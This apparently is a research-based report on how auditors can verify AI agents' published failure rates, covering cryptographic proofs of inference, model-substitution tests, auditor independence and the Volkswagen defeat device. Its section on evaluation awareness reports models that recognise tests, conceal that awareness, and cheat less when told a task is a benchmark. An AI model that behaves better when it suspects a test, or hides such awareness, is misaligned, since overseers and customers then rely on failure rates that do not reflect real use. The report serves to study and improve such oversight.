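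Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit, a system in which the operator first commits to its training data and proves that training on them produced the model's weights. The auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, and the operator returns the result with a proof. An audit could cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Although these models were small, proving a single training step on one image took between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the numerical precision.

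A failure report doesn't need the proof of training, but proofs of arbitrary functions could be useful for logs. An inclusion proof from a Merkle tree shows only that one known crash is in the fleet's log. The operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the whole log contains exactly 20 entries marked as crashes, without revealing any other entry.

### How much proofs cost

Until recently, these proofs worked only for small models. In a test reported by *NanoZK* (2026), the toolkit that South and colleagues used ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine for models more than 512 numbers wide. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is 768 wide. zkLLM, a 2024 system, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters, but *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that it took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion.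 In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* reported that proofs still required too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

Two systems published in November 2026 have made that judgement out of date. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which the AI company built with outside researchers to prove which model produced a reply. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes the other system and compares the two.

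| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them used per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters |
| What one proof covers | By default, the next token after a text of 1,024 tokens | Every token of a reply; tested up to 16,384 tokens, including the prompt |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
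| Cost relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The FlashProve speed and cost figures come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The speed applies to large batches, and *Maverick* (2026) gives 58.8 seconds for a single token proved on its own. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the one previous system to prove this model's output needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

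These proofs are practical for testing. If the refund agent only has to answer "pay" or "refuse", one proved token per request may be enough, and FlashProve could cover 500 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 80 minutes on one GPU. If each task takes 4,096 tokens and the auditor wants the whole reply proved, Sable would need about 13 hours. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents per request of that length, so the test would cost about $32. The auditor would have to download 71 GB of proofs and spend about two and a half hours checking them on one processor core. Since the operator can run the test first and generate the proofs later, these delays would matter little for a quarterly report. Proving the output of agents that work for hours is not yet feasible, because they can process far more than 16,384 tokens.

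Sable's lower-compute proofs leak information about the model's weights. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. An auditor could rerun those models instead, but checking a proof doesn't require a GPU.

#### The model that the proof describes

A proof needs exact arithmetic, but language models normally use rounded arithmetic, whose results can vary with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. Sable and FlashProve therefore both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard set of texts, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version of its model differed from the original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of texts.

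Small differences between tokens often don't change the final answer. On two newer models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. But if the agent's failure rate is 2%, a 1.7-point difference could nearly double it or almost eliminate it. The proof covers only the whole-number version's failure rate, and customers get that version only if the operator also uses it in its service.

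A proof also depends on correctly written software. FlashProve's team proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But Pogorelec reports that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are separate versions, and that the team doesn't promise they match.

#### Cheaper checks that reveal more

An auditor who may hold the model briefly can use *Maverick*, which takes much less computation. The auditor multiplies each of the model's weight matrices Q by a secret random vector e, stores the short result eᵀQ, and deletes the weights. If the operator later claims that Qx = y, the auditor can test whether (eᵀQ)x = eᵀy, which takes far less work than recomputing Qx. The operator does no work beyond running the model.

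*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* instead checks only a path through the network. The reader verifies the path in about 12 milliseconds, but each check reveals the weights along it. Neither method suits the shop, which doesn't want to reveal any weights to the auditor.

### Trusted hardware and proofs compared

| | Trusted hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
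|---|---|---|
| Readers must trust | The hardware maker, and that nobody has broken the chip | The cryptography, and the program that checks the proof |
| Can hide the model from the auditor | Yes | Yes |
| Can hide the test cases from the operator | Yes | No |
| Cost relative to running the model on a GPU | About 48 times in the 2025 prototype; perhaps 5 times with GPU enclaves | 41 to 94 times |
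| Largest model in the tests described here | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 400 billion parameters |

The prototype enclave is more expensive than the newest proofs, mostly because it has no GPU. At its price per token, the test that costs $32 to prove with Sable would cost about $119, even though the enclave's model is only a quarter of the size. An enclave with a GPU would very likely be cheaper than either the prototype or Sable.

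*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties want to trust only cryptography and be able to recheck the evidence later. It recommends trusted hardware when they are willing to trust its maker. By this advice, proofs are the better choice for a failure rate published quarterly, unless the test cases have to stay secret.

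The operator needs both the model and the test cases to generate the proof, so a zero-knowledge proof can hide the cases from the public but not from the operator. The shop wants to hide its model and the auditor wants to hide its test requests, so they need an enclave. If they don't trust the enclave's hardware, the auditor can release the 500 requests after the shop has committed to its model, and use new requests for the next test.

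### What a correct calculation leaves open

Either method can establish that a particular model failed 10 of 500 particular cases under a particular grading program. The published failure rate can still be wrong if the cases, the labels or the data used to calculate it are wrong.

#### Whether the cases represent real use

A proof is just as valid for 500 easy requests as for 500 typical ones. If disputed refunds make up a smaller share of the test than of the shop's actual requests, the proven failure rate will be too low.

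The operator can also try many test sets. Suppose its true failure rate is 2%, and it privately runs 20 sets of 500 typical requests. There is about a 74% chance that at least one set will have five failures or fewer, which would let it publish a proven rate of 1% or less. Ordinary tests take little compute, and the operator has to generate only one proof, for its best set.

To prevent this, the auditor can choose the cases, or the two sides can use public random numbers to draw them from a list of finished tasks that the operator has already committed to. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use public randomness in a similar way to fix the order of training data. The sample would then represent the list, but the operator could still have left tasks off it.

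#### Whether the labels are right

In the worked example, the count depends on the auditor's view that the agent should have refused request 3. If the operator supplied the labels and marked that request "pay", it could produce a valid proof, with the same weights, that the agent made no mistakes.

Honest labelling errors matter most when failures are rare. If 2% of the labels are wrong and the agent actually fails 10 of 500 requests, the test counts about 20 failures, because it marks roughly ten correct decisions as mistakes. When the answers are free text, the grader is often another language model. An enclave or a proof can show which verdict the grader gave, but a person still has to check a sample of the verdicts.

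#### Whether the data were true when they entered

Suppose the fleet's operator commits to all its vehicle logs and proves that they contain 20 crashes. If no log recorded the scraped van, the count is wrong even though the proof is valid. A proof that the logs show no speeding would also miss a car that misread the speed limit. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't protect against somebody manipulating the data before the operator commits to it.

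Signing data at the source can narrow this gap. A camera with its own key could sign each image, and the proof could include a check of the signature. That would stop the operator from editing the images afterwards, but it wouldn't show that the lens was clean, that the camera was switched on, or that nothing happened outside its view. The refund agent is easier to check, because the payment company can sign its ledger entries, and those entries establish whether a refund went through. For crashes, an auditor still has to compare the fleet's proven count with police reports and insurance claims.

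## Whether the system tested is the system deployed

Suppose the auditor's 500 requests are typical, the labels are right, and a proof confirms that the shop's refund agent failed 10 of them. Customers may still see a failure rate well above 2%, for any of three reasons:

- They may be using a different version of the agent from the one the auditor tested.
- The operator may recognise the test and make the agent behave better while it lasts.
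- The agent may behave differently when a request looks like a test, although nobody at the shop arranged this.

The fleet's crash rate comes from ordinary driving, so it largely avoids the problem that the system tested may differ from the system deployed. Test-drive results and most of the figures that developers publish about AI agents do not avoid it.

### Which version is running

An agent's version includes its instructions, tools and harness as well as its model, and a change to any of them can change the failure rate. Waymo, for example, traced some of its school-bus violations to one software release, so a test of the previous release would probably have missed the fault. Most changes are not meant to mislead, and an operator can deal with those by stating which version it tested and when each version was in service. Readers can then also tell when a published rate combines several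 versions.

The version is harder to establish when the shop rents its model from a provider and reaches it through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. The provider could save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, or by answering some requests with a smaller model. Asking the model to identify itself gives little evidence of which version is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the responses were reliable only for the model's family name and developer, and that a provider could usually change even those with one line of instructions.

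Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned the question into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, such as one run from the developer's published weights.

1. The auditor sends 25 prompts to the API, about ten times each, and does the same with the trusted copy. This gives 250 answers from each.
2. A program takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
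3. It adds the average count for pairs from the trusted copy to the average for pairs from the API, then subtracts twice the average for mixed pairs.
4. It shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and repeats the calculation, to see how large a result chance alone would produce.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the API also match at 12, and mixed pairs, with one answer from each, match at 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the API served the same model, mixed pairs would match about as often as the others, and the result would be close to zero.

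In trials with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting a quantized model or watermarked text. It was much less likely to detect the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It always detected a swap between two different models, except within Meta's Llama family. For example, it told the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 apart 75% of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1, and 11 services failed. Some differed from Meta's published weights by as much as a different model would. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies in the study, and its services all passed. The paper discloses the connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

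An honest provider can fail the test, because providers run the same model on different hardware and software. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with randomness switched off, and the outputs never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model. A failed test doesn't show that the service makes more mistakes. On a set of coding tasks, the differences that Gao and colleagues measured between services explained only 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. An auditor who detects a changed model therefore still has to measure its failure rate.

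A provider can make detection harder by using a substitute model for only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's answers with those of a quantized copy, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a service that made no substitutions. With smaller models, it flagged fewer than 20% of cases even when every answer came from the quantized copy.

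*API-TAIL* (2026) does better when the substitute is a different model. It looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any ordinary setting. In 13 of 16 set-ups, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute that wrote 10% of the answers. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. If 50 of 1,000 services were cheating this way, it would catch about 35 but could also flag up to 66 honest ones, so a flag is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

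Even a small share of substituted answers can matter. If the provider sends 10% of the shop's requests to a model that gets 12% of them wrong, the agent's failure rate rises from 2% to 3%.

An outside auditor can't run a closed model's weights, but can compare a reseller's answers with those of the developer's own service, or a service's answers with its own earlier ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official service. The paper warns that passing such a test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the answers the auditor sampled. Attestation can bind every answer to a model version, but the provider must agree to offer it. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it reduced a GPU's output by less than 3% under heavy load.

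### The Volkswagen diesels

All these statistical tests rely on the provider treating the auditor like any other customer. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the company installed software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during a test.

In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software detected these conditions from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On the road it weakened the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

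In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the deception by fitting three diesel cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Repeating the laboratory tests more carefully would not have exposed it, because the laboratory measurements were accurate. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the standard in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to attribute the Volkswagens' excess emissions to the instruments or the roads.

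Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but the California Air Resources Board tested them again and still found excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted what the cars' software did only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. According to the board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, it covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, so regulators had relied on misleading laboratory tests for seven model years.

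Investigators could discover the problem with Volkswagen's software without reading it. They only had to measure the same cars under test conditions and in ordinary use, then ask why the results differed. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the EPA then told carmakers it would add checks to its own testing to look for similar software.

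The provider of an AI model could cheat in the same way. Many test questions are public, and Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise them, answer them with the genuine model and use a cheaper model for all other questions.

### What an auditor can conclude from answers alone

Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang formalized this problem in 2022 for audits of whether a model treats groups of people equally, but the same reasoning applies to failure rates. Suppose the auditor can only send requests and read the answers. After the audit, the operator can use any model that gives the same answers to those requests. The audit is manipulation-proof if every such model has nearly the same failure rate.

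Whether an audit can meet this standard depends on what the auditor knows about the model. If the auditor knows that the refund agent pays every request up to some whole-dollar limit between $0 and $1,000, the auditor can find the limit in ten questions by halving the range each time. The limit then determines the answer to every other request. If the shop answers as though the limit were $50, it has to use that limit afterwards or contradict its answers. But if the agent could be following any rule, the auditor can't infer anything about the 501st request from 500 correct answers.

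Large models are flexible enough to approximate any rule. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) tested models that make decisions from tables of data, and linked a model's flexibility to how hard it is to audit. It concluded that an operator with a large enough model can always game this kind of audit without losing much accuracy, even if the auditor knows what kind of model it is.

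Knowledge of the task can help an auditor detect when an operator alters its answers to appear fair. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) defines an "auditor prior" as the set of models that an auditor could reasonably expect an operator to use for the task. Altered answers may no longer resemble those of any model in that set. The method works only if the auditor's expectations are close to the truth.

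Faked failure rates are harder to detect than faked fairness. An operator that fakes fairness may have to give some wrong answers, which an auditor who knows the right ones can notice. An operator that hides failures gives more right answers than it normally would, so the auditor needs to know how well such agents usually do. If similar agents fail 15 to 40 of the same 500 requests, a result of one failure looks suspicious, though it could be a real improvement. But an operator whose agent would normally fail 40 could reduce the count to 15 without arousing suspicion.

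A more direct remedy is to hide the test requests among those of real customers. Suppose the agent fails 1% of requests that the shop recognises as tests and 6% of all others. With 500 requests each, an open test finds about 5 failures and a hidden one about 30, a gap far too large to be chance. If the shop recognises half of the hidden requests, the hidden test finds only 17 or 18 failures, which understates the true rate, but the gap between the two tests still shows that something is wrong.

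### When the system itself recognises a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, but a language model may notice one without anybody intending it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that the term covers several partly related phenomena: being able to recognise a test, saying that one suspects a test, and acting differently as a result. A high figure for one doesn't imply a high figure for the others.

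Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or real use. Its score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading closed models also scored well above chance.

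Models also raise the possibility that they are being tested without being prompted to. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a report on how easily people can oversee AI systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). But a model that considers the possibility may still decide that the situation is real, or behave the same either way.

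A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor who counted only the disclosures would have thought that awareness was falling. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another language model, makes a more careful comparison between how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. It finds similar levels except in tests that try to get around the model's safeguards. The report concedes that silence is not evidence that the model is unaware.

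There is less evidence on how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic looked for signs of it in Mythos 5.2's internal activity during safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these signs were connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, which a reader would need to know to correct a failure rate.

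A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

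Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model's results look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. This may partly explain peralice's result, since the added line told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour.

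Suppose the refund agent fails 1% of the requests it suspects are tests and 4% of the others. If it suspects that 80% of the auditor's requests are tests, but only 5% of customers' requests, the auditor will measure a failure rate of 1.6%, while customers experience 3.9%. The auditor can't fix this by discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test, because the agent may suspect one without mentioning it. Unusual requests also probably arouse more suspicion, so the remaining runs would contain too many routine ones.

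*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model's output referred to a suspected test so often that the results were unreliable. The equivalent verdict on a published failure rate would be "undecidable".

### Measuring in ordinary use

The most reliable way around all three problems is to measure failures while the deployed system does its normal work, because there is then no test for the operator or the model to recognise. For the refund agent, the auditor can check a random sample of finished refunds against the payment ledger. This estimates the failure rate that customers experienced, even if a cheaper model, a dishonest shop or an agent that recognised the test had made test results differ from ordinary use.

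The first problem is privacy, because refund requests contain names, addresses and purchases, and conversations with a general chatbot can be far more intimate. OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually can't share users' conversations with outside evaluators, so the most informative evidence about how models behave often stays with the companies that built them. An auditor of the shop could work with less data, such as the amount, the decision and the ledger entry, but would then miss failures that only the customer's message reveals.

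The auditor also gives up control over the conditions. If one refund request in 1,000 is an attempted fraud, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three, far too few to show how well the agent resists fraud. OpenAI says of its own models that real traffic represents only the risks that occur above a certain frequency, while a constructed test can target very rare ones. Hills, traffic and weather likewise change a car's emissions from one drive to the next, whereas a laboratory can repeat the same test exactly.

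*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, also from OpenAI, offers a compromise. Before releasing a new model, the company uses it to replay past conversations and counts how often it misbehaves. These replays predicted misbehaviour after release better than a set of deliberately difficult real conversations did. In the replays, the models' estimated evaluation awareness was also much closer to its level in real use than it was in traditional tests.

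The difficulty is greatest for agents that use tools. Replaying a refund request, for example, requires a simulated payment system that responds as the real one would have but sends no money. If the simulation is unrealistic, the agent could behave differently. OpenAI considers this a central challenge but has some evidence that developers can overcome it.

Outsiders without access to a company's private records can replay public chats instead. OpenAI found that forecasts based on public collections, such as WildChat, were still informative. This would help much less for the refund agent, because a public collection is unlikely to contain many refund disputes.

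## The independence and access of third-party auditors

Checking random refunds against the payment ledger, or the fleet's crash list against police reports, takes somebody from outside the company. The public usually sees only that auditor's conclusion. An audit will bring a false figure to light only if four things hold:

- The auditor can see the evidence that would expose it.
- The auditor can judge that evidence.
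- The auditor gains nothing from a favourable finding.
- The auditor can publish an unfavourable one.

If any of these fails, the scraped van can stay off the fleet's list. An auditor who receives only the list of 20 crashes can't find a crash that was left off it, and one who receives the raw vehicle logs may not know how to read them. An auditor who finds the scrape but hopes for next year's contract may accept the operator's figure of $900 for the damage. If the auditor does object, the contract may let the operator keep the report private.

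### When the audited company pays

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable AI models, gives two examples of how this arrangement can fail. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Arthur Andersen risked losing both fees if it audited honestly. Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, partly through employees who were supposed to represent the regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from management. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

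Scandals show that dependent auditors can fail, but not how often. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured how often such auditors failed in the Indian state of Gujarat and tested a remedy.

Gujarat had required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Each factory hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

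The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
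4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with repeat measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 85% of readings were within the legal limits, but only 56% of the repeat readings were. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

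The reforms cut the gap between the compliance rate auditors reported and the rate found when measurements were repeated from 29 percentage points to about 5. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems and reported more violations under the reformed one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system than at the others. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, but Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

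The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

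The experiment tested the four reforms together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group just when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

### Applying the reforms to vehicles and AI

Repeat measurement works well for AI agents. A second auditor can recheck a random fifth of the refunds that the first auditor checked, because the ledger will still show the same payments. For vehicle crashes, which can't be repeated, a second auditor can still match police reports and insurance claims to the fleet's list again. But if both auditors see only records that the operator selected, they will get the same wrong number.

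Paying auditors for accuracy works only where there is a right answer to compare their findings with. Whether a refund reached the customer is a matter of fact, but two competent engineers may disagree about whether a takeover prevented a crash, and paying one to agree with the other would reward conformity.

Random assignment requires several auditors who can do the job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the bodies assessing the safety of the most advanced AI employ only a few hundred people on that work, many of them specialists in a single risk. If only one organisation can assess a model for biological weapons risk, that assessment cannot be assigned at random. A new auditor may also need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning the client's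 affairs is expensive.

The shortage should matter less for auditing failure rates. Matching police reports to a crash list takes care and knowledge of the reporting rules, but no expertise in neural networks, so an accounting firm could do much of it. The firm would need an engineer for harder questions, such as whether a gap in a vehicle log was caused by a fault or a deletion.

Paying auditors from a common fund is simpler in principle than in practice. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money, so the experiment didn't test a levy on the factories. Brundage and colleagues suggest possible payers including insurers, a fund run by the regulator, and an industry levy, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work. An insurer is a plausible payer for a robotaxi fleet because it loses money when it underestimates the crash rate, though it also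 wants to keep the fleet as a customer.

A weaker safeguard is to limit the share of an auditor's annual fees that comes from any one client. Other professions often set the threshold at 10% or 15%. To keep every client below 15%, a firm needs at least seven clients, which would be hard if it audits only the leading AI developers.

### What the auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of access to an AI system. The first three are cumulative, and the fourth is separate.

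| Access | What the auditor gets | What this adds for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends requests and reads the answers | A failure rate on test requests |
| Gray-box | Also sees part of the workings, such as the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it gives to possible words | Signs that the agent guessed, or suspected a test |
| White-box | Also sees the weights, the architecture and all internal activity | A search for suspicion of a test that the agent doesn't put into words |
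| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, logs, training data, staff records and special versions of the model | The list of tasks attempted, past failures, and how the shop counted them |

An auditor checking a published failure rate often needs outside-the-box access more than white-box access, because the model's weights don't record how many refunds the shop attempted last quarter. For the fleet, the most useful documents are probably the vehicle logs and the file of crashes that employees decided not to report.

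Companies grant much less access than this. As of January 2026, most outside AI evaluators could only query the models, and they rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model before its release. Some companies limited queries so tightly that testing was slow, or updated the model halfway through testing, which made the earlier results obsolete.

Better access doesn't guarantee that the evidence is genuine, because an auditor with every internal document may still be reading a log that the operator has edited.

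### How much confidence an audit gives

Auditors in other fields distinguish two degrees of confidence. Limited assurance usually takes a negative form, such as "Nothing we saw suggests that the list of crashes is incomplete." Reasonable assurance takes more work and supports a positive statement, such as "In our opinion, the list is complete in all material respects." Reasonable assurance is still not a guarantee, and the word "material" allows small errors.

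A reader can easily mistake an auditor's statement that nothing suggested an omission for a finding that nothing was omitted. An auditor who spent two days with a fleet's crash list could truthfully make the first statement even if the evidence was insufficient to determine whether the list was complete.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much to trust an audit of an AI developer. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

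| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries, some internal documents, a few interviews | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; dangers that standard tests reveal | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
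| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; material misstatements | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

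At level 1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At level 2, the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered directly, and confirms that the model it is examining is the one customers use. From level 3 upwards, the auditor's pay must not come from the company it audits.

The paper rates AI developers, but the levels can be adapted to the fleet. At level 1, the auditor reads the crash list and written procedures and misses the scrape. At level 2, the auditor samples the decisions not to report and may come across the $900 estimate for the van's door. At level 3, the auditor sees every log as the cars write it and could notice software that filters out light contacts. But if no sensor registered the scrape, even a level 4 audit of the company won't find it, although the van driver's insurer might know about it.

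In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best existing practice, and most assessments fell short of it. They thought level 2 was achievable by mid-2026 with enough investment, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest. They recommended level 1 for all developers of advanced AI, and level 2 soon for the leading ones.

Level 1 and 2 audits are better at finding mistakes than lies, which is a serious limitation if an operator might manipulate its own figures. Financial audits have the same weakness. The public tends to think they rule out fraud, but auditors promise much less. Comparing the fleet's list with police reports and insurance claims, which the operator can't edit, is a cheaper way to guard against manipulation than a level 3 audit. An AI developer's internal tests may have no outside record to compare with.

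### AI auditors that share a model's blind spots

Auditors increasingly use AI agents to do some of the checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an auditor can then be independent on paper and still make the same mistakes as the system it checks. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- **Principal:** who controls the auditor. Self-review scores 0, a second team in the same company 1, an outside firm that the company pays 2, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays 3.
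- **Substrate:** which technical components the auditor shares with the system. The same model and tools score 0, and having no learned component in common scores 3.
- **Evidence:** who could have altered the records undetected. The agent's own account scores 0, logs that the provider controls 1, signed logs with outside checkpoints 2, and records from attested hardware 3.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. It therefore gets a 0 if the model being audited does the checking, even if the regulator appointed the auditor.

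An AI auditor may miss the same failures as the system it audits. If each misses a given failure with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the probability that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p). Suppose a shop's agent and its AI auditor would each overlook 10% of forged receipts. Out of 1,000 forgeries, the agent accepts 100. The auditor catches 90 of those if the two models' misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only nine if ρ is 0.9.

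Adding more AI auditors helps less than their number suggests, because their judgments tend to be correlated. If the correlation between auditors is ρ, a panel of n is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent auditors, so with a correlation of 0.5 no panel is equivalent to more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. Those judges were scoring text, not auditing, so the figure may not apply exactly to auditors, but it suggests that using models from different vendors solves only part of the problem.

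An ordinary program that compares each refund with the ledger avoids this problem because it shares no model with the agent. It can still fail if it reads the ledger through the same faulty connection as the agent, or if its author misunderstood the refund policy. When a vendor won't disclose which model its auditing agent uses, the protocol caps the substrate score at 1. It also requires a named human to issue the final opinion.

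The overall grade is only a rough guide to an auditor's chance of finding and reporting a fault that the agent missed. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, that chance is at least 52% for an in-house team with a different vendor's AI model and attested records. It can be as low as 46% for an outside auditor who scores 2 on every scale, yet the in-house team gets the lower grade. These percentages come from values that the researchers assumed, and nobody has tested the protocol on real audits.

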